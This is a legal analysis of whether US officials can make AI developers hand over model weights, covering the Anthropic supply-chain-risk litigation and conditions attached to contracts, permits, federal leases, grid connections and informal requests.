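The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

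The D.C. Circuit heard argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on May 19 and ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one. The statute at issue, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over its use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

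Anthropic had argued that the statute requires some bad intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to include skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

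The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. It accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion hurt the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

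On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

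### What the timing can prove

Both courts relied on the order of events. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Lin pointed out that the usage restrictions were just as old, and that the Pentagon had accepted them for two years without calling them a security risk.

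Neither argument is conclusive, because Anthropic's public statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a criticism, and the officials who punished the company the next day could have been reacting to either.

The scope of the punishment is better evidence of why the government acted. Katsas's explanation is plausible for the exclusion his court reviewed, because a department that cannot get the contract term it wants has an obvious reason to remove the product from its own systems. It does not explain why a defence contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work. Lin reviewed that wider ban and the order to every federal agency, and her explanation of those measures is much more convincing.

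### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

The same distinction would decide most disputes about weights. If an agency wants a copy and the developer will not sell one, the agency can buy from a competitor that will. The developer loses the contract but keeps its weights and the rest of its business. Losing a contract this way is an ordinary risk of selling to a large customer, as drug companies found in their dispute with Medicare.

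An agency can no longer rely on *Perkins* if it tries to damage the rest of a developer's business. A private customer can stop buying from a supplier, but it cannot declare the supplier a threat to the nation or forbid thousands of other companies to deal with it. The Second Circuit made a similar distinction in the Medicare litigation.

Excluding a company from an agency's supply chain falls between the two. An agency that does not trust a model has good reason to keep it out of both its own work and its contractors' work. But the exclusion also lets officials use other companies' contracts as leverage, and contractors may cut more ties with the excluded company than the law requires. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't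 Contractors*.

Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to order Anthropic to supply its product, whether or not the company wanted a contract. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply. A developer that sells only access to its models could therefore object that it does not supply its weights. A developer that had already delivered copies of its weights to other customers would find that objection harder to make.

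### If the dispute had been about weights

When Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models, he was asking for freedom to use them, not custody of the weights. The Pentagon already had much practical control over the models. Anthropic supplied each one to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the Pentagon tested it, and after deployment Anthropic could neither see the prompts nor change the model. This arrangement was closer to having a usable copy than to an ordinary subscription, although Anthropic supplied the models voluntarily and the contract limited what users could do with them.

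The arrangement weakens one argument for demanding a deposit. If a developer cannot switch off a deployed model, the Pentagon does not need another copy to keep it running, though it would still depend on the developer for the next model. A deposit would also do little to address the government's later fear of secret tampering, because a copy of a sabotaged model would contain the same sabotage. Having the weights might help testers find it, but that would justify only a temporary copy for testing.

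If Hegseth had demanded the weights and Anthropic had refused privately, without criticising anyone, the company could hardly have claimed retaliation for speech. Its due-process claim would have been just as strong, because the right to notice does not depend on what the company refused.

The statutory claim would depend on which court's approach prevailed. Lin's reading of "adversary" protects a company that openly declines to sell its weights. The D.C. Circuit's definitions are more worrying for developers. The statute at issue there mentions manipulating a product's "distribution", and a developer that keeps its weights controls their distribution and declines to allow some uses of them. Read literally, that language would make almost any company that licenses software a supply chain risk. A court would probably try to avoid that result, perhaps by requiring the Pentagon to show why less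 intrusive measures, such as a subscription with guaranteed service, would not be enough.

Anthropic did not claim in either of its lawsuits that the government had taken its property. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and this finding defeated the company's speech claim. But in a dispute over weights, the same finding might help a developer bring a property claim. A developer that refuses to give up its weights without adequate payment is asserting a property right, and *Koontz* held that officials burden this right when they withhold a benefit because an owner insists on it.

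The government would reply that the contract price was the developer's compensation. That is a good answer for the contract it offered, but a poor one for the sales to other companies that the developer would lose by declining, since nobody offered to compensate it for those.

### The bid for a $200 million contract

In the running example, adding a usable copy of the weights to the $200 million contract at the same price cuts the developer's expected gain from $80 million to about $64 million. The developer could ask for $216 million to make up the difference, but it would still gain from the contract with the copy included at any price above about $136 million, which covers the work and the risk. A sealed copy held in escrow would justify asking for only about $9 million more.

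The developer should also negotiate how many machines the Pentagon may run the copy on, whether other agencies may have it, and when officials must delete it. Without these terms, the developer may have sold something close to a permanent licence. If officials ask for a copy after signing a commercial contract, they normally need the developer's agreement to change the terms. But they can usually end the contract for the government's convenience, which weakens the developer's right to refuse.

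Suppose the developer will not sell a copy at any price. Assume also that companies with Pentagon contracts account for $150 million of the model's expected earnings, including $30 million from their work on those contracts.

| The Pentagon's response | Cost to the developer | Would it probably stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys from a competitor | $80 million | Yes |
| Also excludes the model from its contractors' Pentagon work | $110 million | Uncertain while the full D.C. Circuit considers Anthropic's petition |
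| Also forbids its contractors to deal with the developer at all | $230 million | No. The government conceded that it had no statutory authority for such a ban |

The $110 million figure is probably too low, because some contractors would drop the model rather than track which employees may use it for which job. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February announcements. The company estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the contract it had refused to change.

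A developer facing losses of that size might hand over a copy of its weights before any court could rule. Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, which is quick for a federal court, but it had refused to change the terms on its product in the meantime. A developer that gave in during those 27 days could perhaps recover money later, but officials would keep whatever they had learned from the weights.

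## Data-center permits, federal land and power

Officials who decide whether a company may fill a wetland or draw power from the grid are not buying a model, so they cannot use a purchase to justify asking for a copy of the weights. Congress has told them to consider water or electricity, not AI. A demand for weights is therefore hardest to defend when the developer only wants to build a data center on its own land. It is easier to defend when the developer wants to build on federal land, because the government owns that land.

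### Who decides what

The new 500-megawatt site in the running example would need approvals from several bodies, and most of them are not federal.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What they may consider | Could custody of weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Land use, noise, traffic, water | No |
| New power plants and lines | State siting board or utility commission | Need, cost, route, environment | No |
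| Wetlands permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Damage to waters, and a broad "public interest" | Only on a very stretched reading |
| Air permit | State agency applying the federal Clean Air Act | Emissions from turbines and backup generators | No |
| Lease of federal land | The agency that manages the land | Return to the government, and the agency's mission | Perhaps |
| Transmission service | Grid operator or utility, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Capacity, reliability, cost | No |
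| Retail electricity | Local utility, under a state commission | Price and terms of supply | No |

Federal officials cannot order a county to use its zoning power for them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers, and the same reasoning would stop the federal government from making a zoning board collect model weights. A state or county could ask for weights for itself, but it would have little use for them. The land-use tests would also apply to it directly, since all the Supreme Court's cases on those tests, from *Nollan* to *Sheetz*, involved state or local permits.

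### Wetlands and air permits

Under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, a company needs a permit from the Army Corps to fill federally protected wetlands. The Corps' regulations require it to weigh a project's benefits against its harms, considering a long list of factors that includes conservation, flood hazards, energy needs and safety. An official determined to ask for model weights would start with the last factor, "the needs and welfare of the people". The official could argue that people are safer if their government can keep using the best AI models in a war.

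A federal trial court in Massachusetts rejected a similarly broad use of the permit power in *Mall Properties v. Marsh* (1987). The Corps had refused a permit for a shopping mall in North Haven, Connecticut, because the mall would hurt the economy of neighbouring New Haven. The judge held that the Corps could not rely on economic harm that did not come from changes to the physical environment. The decision does not bind other courts, but custody of a model's weights has even less to do with a site's water than New Haven's economy did.

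The Corps' own, even stricter rules have long required a condition to relate directly to the project's impacts and to suit their scope and degree, which is close to what *Nollan* and *Dolan* require. A developer could therefore defeat a demand for its weights under those rules, without relying on the Constitution.

The deposit is not a benefit of the project, because the developer could hand over a copy of the weights without building anything. The government might reply that the copy would make the data center more useful to the country, which could justify a permit in a close case. But if the Corps could count benefits that do not come from the project, any applicant could get a permit by donating to a good cause.

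A developer also has better access to the courts than it would in a dispute over a chip licence. If the Corps offers a permit on unacceptable terms, the developer can decline it and appeal to a more senior Corps official, who should normally decide within about 90 days. The developer can then sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not cover export controls. A judge could decide the constitutional claim without extending the land-use tests to a new kind of case.

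Officials may have less leverage over these permits than they expect. Some sites no longer need one, because the Supreme Court in *Sackett v. EPA* (2023) limited federal protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to rivers, lakes and similar waters. A project that fills half an acre or less can often use a general permit that the Corps has already issued for commercial building.

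Air permits leave even less room for demanding model weights. A data center may need one for its gas turbines or diesel generators, and the agency decides what pollution controls to require. The Clean Air Act treats national security as a reason to relax limits. The President may exempt a plant from limits on toxic air pollutants for up to two years at a time if this serves national security and the technology to comply is not available. Nobody is entitled to an exemption, so officials could bargain over one more easily than over a permit, but a copy of the weights would not help show that the technology is unavailable.

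### Whether a landlord may set any terms

Constitutional limits apply to a lease of federal land, but the land-use tests probably do not, because they protect owners who want to build on their own property. In *Rudder v. United States* (1955), a public housing authority in Washington tried to evict tenants who would not certify that they belonged to no organisation on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups. The D.C. Circuit stopped the evictions, saying that "the government as landlord is still the government". A federal lease therefore could not forbid a developer from criticising the Pentagon.

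Tenants and neighbours of the federal government have had less success in keeping their property from it, as the Wyoming rancher Frank Robbins found in *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007). The Bureau of Land Management had obtained an easement over a road across the ranch but failed to record it, so Robbins bought the ranch free of it. Officials wanted him to grant a new one without payment. By his account, when he refused, they cancelled his own right of way over federal land, pursued him for grazing violations and pressed criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him.

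The Supreme Court would not let Robbins sue the officials for damages. It thought that judges would struggle to tell retaliation from hard bargaining, and that a public landowner may legitimately want an easement. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the Constitution, and Robbins could have challenged many of their decisions individually. But a developer that refused to give up its weights, then met a series of small difficulties with its federal lease, would have the same trouble recovering damages.

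Federal land statutes also set some limits. The Pentagon's leasing statute requires fair market value and lists what the military may accept instead of cash, including services related to activities on the leased property. Running a model there for the Pentagon might count as such a service, but a permanent copy of the weights is harder to fit into the list because it would remain useful elsewhere. The statute governing power lines across Bureau of Land Management land is about protecting the land and the public's interest in it, so it gives no obvious basis for demanding weights.

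### What President Biden asked of tenants

The most detailed terms for AI companies on federal land appeared in the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, as Executive Order 14141. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to identify, if possible, at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier data centers. As far as existing law allowed, the leases were to require companies to:

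- follow security standards for property developed, used or stored at the site, "including AI model weights";
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body, to help it evaluate models developed, run or stored there;
- report who had invested in the data center and its models, and limit the role of investors whom officials considered a security risk;
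- give the government access to models for national-security work on terms "no less favorable than current market rates".

None of these requires developers to deposit a copy of their model weights with the government. The order's drafters could easily have asked for one, since it defined "model weight" and used the term in provisions on security and on tenants' commercial plans.

The promise of access comes closest to requiring developers to hand over model weights. It does not specify whether access means a subscription or a set of files. A usable copy would reduce dependence on one supplier, or "vendor lock-in", which Biden also wanted agencies to avoid. But the reference to market rates implies that the government would pay, and a developer that sells only subscriptions has no market rate for a copy.

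The terms about models were also mostly limited to what a company trained, ran or stored at the site, rather than everything it owned. A court that asked only whether a condition stayed within its programme would probably have upheld them. But the limit would have given less protection to a developer that moved all its best models to the site.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 with his *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. He also told the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support qualifying projects, possibly with loans, grants and tax incentives. Officials could also attach conditions to that support, which courts would probably treat more like a contract than a permit.

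### What the Energy Department wants from tenants now

The Energy Department still offers land for data centers, but its public documents deal mainly with money, construction and electricity. In its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the department listed 16 possible sites and asked whether companies might share computing power with its researchers. It later chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

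In Idaho, the department wanted rent mainly in cash, though applicants could propose contributions in kind (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025, *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*). Tenants had to find their own electricity, water and fibre connections (Hogan Lovells, *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*), so a developer with a federal lease may still need a utility.

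A procurement website's summary of the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* for Oak Ridge describes a lease of 20 to 30 years. Tenants must be majority American-owned, officials keep a right of entry, and the department can end the lease because of a national emergency or a change in the laboratory's mission. "Return to the Government" is one of the two leading selection criteria.

For federal land, that criterion is the most likely route to a deposit of weights, because officials would not have to demand anything. A developer competing for the site could offer a copy of its weights in its bid, and its rivals might feel they had to match the offer. A court would almost certainly call this a voluntary exchange. The department would still have to decide what the copy was worth and explain how it was relevant to leasing the land.

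The first companies selected are not frontier AI developers. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's nuclear-weapons agency, NNSA, picked the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). Nine days later the department named the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, with NextEra Energy building its power supply (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

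Neither announcement mentions AI models or weights. Amentum's selection only opened negotiations, so its lease could still contain unannounced terms. But if the department wanted weights, Amentum or Brookfield would have to get them from an AI company that rented space in the building, and that company could look for space elsewhere before moving in.

Once a developer has leased federal land itself and built a data center on it, leaving would be much harder. Suppose officials ask for its model weights in the tenth year of the lease and hint that a national emergency might otherwise require them to end it. The developer would be defending a property right it already had. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), two companies had paid $156 million for offshore oil leases before Congress changed the rules for approving their plans. The Supreme Court held that the government had broken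 its contracts and must return the money. A developer could rely on that ruling, but a broad termination clause would weaken its claim, and a refund would not give it back its data center.

### Federal rules for large power users

Congress divided electricity regulation between the federal government and the states. FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and must ensure that their terms are just, reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. States oversee retail sales and decide where data centers and power plants may go.

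In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 megawatts. FERC asked for comments on whether customers that agree to cut their use when the grid is under stress should get faster connection studies, perhaps within 60 days, and whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Both ideas attach only electricity-related conditions to a connection.

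FERC responded with orders to individual grid operators rather than a national rule. It issued them to six operators on June 18, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *FERC Orders Grid Operators to Fast-Track Data Center Connections* (2026). Each operator had to defend its existing terms or explain how to improve them. The orders gave detailed guidance but set no single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). They stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin's *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026).

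One of the orders went to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested a threshold of 50 megawatts and studies lasting 60 to 90 days. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, but accepted that states would still regulate retail sales and the siting of large projects.

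On October 9 FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan under which data centers without matching new generation could have lost power first when supplies ran short. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In some of the proposals they filed on November 16, grid operators again ask customers to bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's plan at least addressed a shortage of electricity, whereas a rule that put data centers at the back of the queue because their owners refused to hand over model weights would not address anything FERC regulates.

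In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress's instruction to serve the public interest did not authorise the commission, FERC's predecessor, to promote public welfare in general. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had asked the commission to forbid job discrimination by the companies it regulated. The commission could stop companies from passing the costs of discrimination on to customers, because those costs affected prices, but it could not regulate hiring for its own sake. Custody of model weights is no more closely related to the price of electricity than hiring is.

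National security enters electricity law mainly through emergency powers. The Energy Secretary can order temporary connections and deliveries of power in a war or a shortage, and a developer that needs power quickly might welcome such an order. But the order must be meant to meet the emergency in electricity supply, and depositing model weights would not add to that supply.

### Whether needing power makes the demand coercive

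The drug-price cases suggest that a court will not find a condition on power coercive just because a data center cannot run without electricity, even though that need makes the condition seem more coercive than one on a contract. It matters more whether the developer already had a right to the power.

That right usually comes from a utility's duty to serve everyone in its area who meets its published terms, without undue discrimination. State courts have long held that a utility may not refuse service because of a collateral matter, such as a debt for something else. This rule is much like an essential-nexus test, but it is far older and binds private companies. A utility that refused to connect a data center until its owner deposited model weights would plainly break this rule.

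In *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Crafts, whose power a city utility had cut off in a billing dispute, had a property right in continued service because Tennessee law allowed the utility to disconnect them only for good cause. The Court also called utility service "a necessity of modern life", but it did not rely on necessity alone. The operator of an existing data center could often make the same property argument. The operator of a new one has a weaker claim, because the grid may not yet be able to deliver the 500 megawatts it needs.

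FERC has not settled how far a grid operator may go in refusing to connect large customers. It denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor that sought to establish PJM's authority to reject them, but it was considering the same issues in other cases, according to RTO Insider. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM had no good way to manage growth, but opposed "rationing" connections. For now, a developer can be more confident of eventually getting a connection than of when it will get one.

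The federal government itself sells power through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplies most of Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states. Its territory includes Oak Ridge, so a tenant there could have the government as both landlord and power supplier, and a tenant that turned down one federal body might have to depend on another.

### When a private utility passes on the demand

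Most utilities that serve large data centers are private companies, which the Constitution usually does not bind. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania company cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity without the notice and hearing that a government body would have owed her. The Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional claim, even though the state regulated the company closely. If a utility demanded model weights purely for its own purposes, the developer would have to rely on the utility's duty to serve its customers.

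The Constitution does apply if the utility is acting for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require private railways to test some employees for drugs and alcohol. The Court treated the tests as government searches because officials had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that they favoured it and wanted the results. A utility that told a developer to send its weights to an Energy Department server would be in a similar position, and the destination would be good evidence that the government was behind the request.

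The developer's task is harder if the utility never mentions weights and says only that its study is taking longer than expected. To bring a constitutional claim, the developer would have to prove that officials caused the delay. It could instead file an undue-discrimination complaint with FERC or the state commission, where it would need to show only that the utility had treated it worse than similar customers without a good reason, for instance by connecting several that applied later.

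### Three approvals for one site

The developer could offset the ten acres of wetland it wants to fill by restoring twenty elsewhere. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 an acre, that might cost $2 million. Handing over a sealed copy of its weights would then reduce no harm, because the restoration would already have offset all of it.

Suppose the developer instead moves to federal land, where a fair rent is $12 million a year for 20 years, and the agency wants a usable copy of the model. Handing over the copy would cost the developer about $96 million, which a rent cut of about $7.7 million a year would offset at an interest rate of 5%. An agency that offers such a cut is buying the copy. If it charges the full rent and wants the copy as well, the developer can build on private land, so a court would probably treat the developer's signature as voluntary. The developer would have a better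 objection if the agency asked for a model that the developer never meant to train or run at the site.

If every month of waiting for a grid connection cost the developer $25 million, a four-month delay would cost it $100 million, slightly more than handing over a usable copy of the weights would. The developer might hand over the weights to avoid the delay, even if the demand had no legal basis.

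| Demand for weights, from most to least defensible | Main obstacle for the government | Would it probably stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lease | Whether the leasing statute allows a copy as part of the price | Probably, for a model used at the site and if the developer knew the term before signing |
| Grid connection | No authority under electricity law, and the duty to serve | Probably not |
| Wetlands permit | The Corps' own rules, then *Nollan* and *Dolan* | Almost certainly not |

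The grid connection ranks above the wetlands permit only because the developer might have to prove that the government was responsible for the utility's demand. In practice, the grid connection may be more dangerous. A developer can often redesign a site to avoid a wetland, but every data center needs electricity, and few companies can quickly build 500 megawatts of their own generating capacity.

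## How the form of the demand changes the case: informal requests, agency terms and statutes

A developer with a good constitutional argument still needs a court that can hear it and order a useful remedy, which depends partly on how officials make the demand. They could ask for a copy of the weights over the phone, make handing one over a condition of a licence or contract, or persuade Congress to require it. A phone call has the least legal authority but is also the hardest to challenge, because the developer may have no document to show a judge and good reason to stay on friendly terms with the caller.

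### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, is the main public basis for informal requests to frontier developers. Its 30-day review applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using classified tests of what systems can do in cyber operations.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to selected "trusted partners", not before release to the public. The order does not say when the government's access ends or how long the partners may have the model to themselves. Officials had first planned on 90 days.

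Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order rejects that idea by disclaiming mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still treats the order as a significant change that is "voluntary in form" but directly involves the administration in testing models before release for the first time.

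The order invokes no particular statute, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the scheme compulsory without one. An official who asked for weights under the order would therefore have no power to insist. The order's last section also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that wants the promised intellectual-property protection needs a signed agreement.

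SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the White House invited AI companies to review the resulting framework on August 3. The White House has not published the framework, which makes a lawsuit harder because a judge cannot easily tell whether an official followed it or improvised.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. OpenAI had already shown officials what the new models could do. At the officials' request, it released the models only to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

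The Center for American Progress, which recounts these events, argues that they amount to licensing. The government decided who could get the model early and when everyone else could, and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic. The administration calls the arrangement voluntary, and it can cite the order's wording and OpenAI's agreement.

The wording shows what authority the administration claims, but not whether OpenAI felt free to refuse. A company's cooperation also doesn't prove that anyone threatened it. Just Security suggests that the leading developers could gain from government approval, since it would mark them out as responsible and help keep smaller rivals out of the market. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company wanted compulsory evaluations. The Center's account is probably right about the pressure, but a court would want evidence of what officials said to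 OpenAI, and little of that is public.

The administration has continued to rely on promises from companies. In September six companies signed a safety accord that Trump called "morally binding", with no announced means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the commitments Stan lists involves handing over weights. But Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, is the Pentagon official who had threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls. If he asked a developer for a copy of its weights, the developer might reasonably take that threat into account.

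### When a request becomes a threat

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped supplying them and collected unsold copies from shops.

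In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island had set up an unconstitutional system of censorship, although the state said it had only given advice. The justices looked at what the state's commission was trying to achieve and how a distributor would understand its letters, not at whether the commission had any formal power.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten to use their powers against a business in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

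Courts deciding whether an official made a threat consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the listener, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. Power over the listener matters particularly for AI, because the Commerce Department can require a licence from a single company by letter. If a Commerce official said that a copy of the weights "would be remembered" when the next chip licence came up, a court could easily find a threat. A court would find it harder to treat the same remark as a threat if it came from a scientist at Los Alamos, which has no regulatory power.

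A developer that gets such a call should reply in writing and ask whether the deposit is a condition of anything. An answer of no is useful evidence if the developer's licence later stalls, and an answer of yes gives it a written demand to challenge.

### Whether the rule protects property

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were both about speech, and a request for weights does not normally suppress any. There is also good reason to treat property differently, because the government may ask to buy something but may never silence critics for their opinions. A request for a copy is therefore not suspicious in itself.

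*Koontz* protects an applicant from a demand for property but does not settle how specific the demand must be. A court could decide that by borrowing the test for a threat from *Vullo*, a speech case, and asking whether a reasonable company would have understood the official to be threatening its application. No Supreme Court decision requires courts to extend the test to property cases.

Even if a court took that step, the developer might get no money from the officials personally. In *Wilkie*, the Supreme Court rejected a damages claim by the Wyoming rancher who said that officials had harassed him to get an easement. In 2025 the Second Circuit held that Vullo was immune from the NRA's damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer would do better to seek an order against the agency.

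The speech cases are more helpful when officials pressure a third party. In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued over the commission's letters to their distributor, and the NRA sued over threats to its insurers. A developer could likewise sue if officials told its cloud company to stop renting it servers until it deposited its weights. It would have to prove that officials caused the refusal. Social media users failed to prove this in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. A cloud company, by contrast, has no obvious reason of its own to want a customer to deposit its weights with the government.

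If a developer willingly hands over a copy of its weights and asks for nothing in return, it has no claim. The agency may not be allowed to accept the copy, since federal agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, but the Commerce Department has that permission.

### Who can challenge a written term, and when

A written term gives the developer something to sue over. In most disputes with federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review only final action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), this means that the agency has finished making up its mind and that its decision has legal consequences. A phone call has neither feature. A permit that the agency offers only with a deposit has both, and so does a refusal because the applicant would not agree to one. (Export licensing is exempt from this kind of review, so the developer would have to rely mainly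 on the Constitution there.)

The developer need not wait for a fine before going to court. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land they had filled, with penalties of up to $75,000 a day if they disobeyed. The agency argued that they should wait until it sued them, but the Supreme Court unanimously let them challenge the order at once.

A company can challenge the terms of a contract competition in court without proving that it would have won. In *Northeastern Florida Contractors v. Jacksonville* (1993), builders challenged a city programme that reserved some contracts for businesses owned by women and minorities. The Court let them sue because they were able and ready to bid and the programme stopped them from bidding on equal terms. A developer that wants to challenge a deposit term should therefore prepare a genuine bid, since a general objection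 to the Pentagon's policy would not be enough.

A developer should also object to the requirement early. In *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), a ferry company objected to the terms of a competition after losing the contract to carry visitors to Alcatraz. The Federal Circuit held that a bidder who can see a defect in the terms must object before bidding closes. A developer that challenges the requirement as unlawful only after losing to a rival willing to supply its weights will probably be too late.

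### What a signature gives up

People can waive constitutional rights by contract, and companies with good lawyers find it particularly hard to undo the waiver later. In *D. H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick* (1972), a warehouse company had agreed that a creditor could obtain a court judgment against it without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement because the company had signed knowingly, with legal advice, and had received easier payment terms in return. A judge would view a frontier AI developer in much the same way.

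An agreement to deposit weights does not automatically include a promise never to sue over them, so officials may ask for one. *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987) suggests that courts would sometimes enforce it. Prosecutors in New Hampshire had dropped charges against Bernard Rumery after he promised not to sue the town or its officials. The Court held him to this, noting that he was an experienced businessman with a lawyer and had taken three days to decide. It also considered whether the prosecutor had a legitimate reason for wanting the promise. A developer that had three days to consider a deposit would be in a similar position, but one that had 90 minutes, as Anthropic did to obey the June export order, would have a much better case against enforcement.

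The developer should at least limit what it agrees to. Consent to a copy for testing does not obviously cover using that copy for intelligence work. A written reservation of rights would not make the deposit involuntary, just as signing under protest did not make Boehringer's Medicare agreement involuntary. But the reservation would make it harder for the government to argue that the developer had knowingly given up its claims.

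### An injunction or compensation

A developer that sues before depositing its weights can ask a federal district court to strike down the condition. If it has already deposited them, its main remedy is compensation from the United States, which it can claim under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims, normally within six years.

Courts rarely block a taking when the owner can claim compensation later, a rule the Supreme Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A developer that wants to keep its weights therefore needs more than a takings claim. It needs an objection that payment would not cure, such as that officials had no authority to impose the condition, that the condition is unrelated to the benefit, or that copying the weights would be an unreasonable search.

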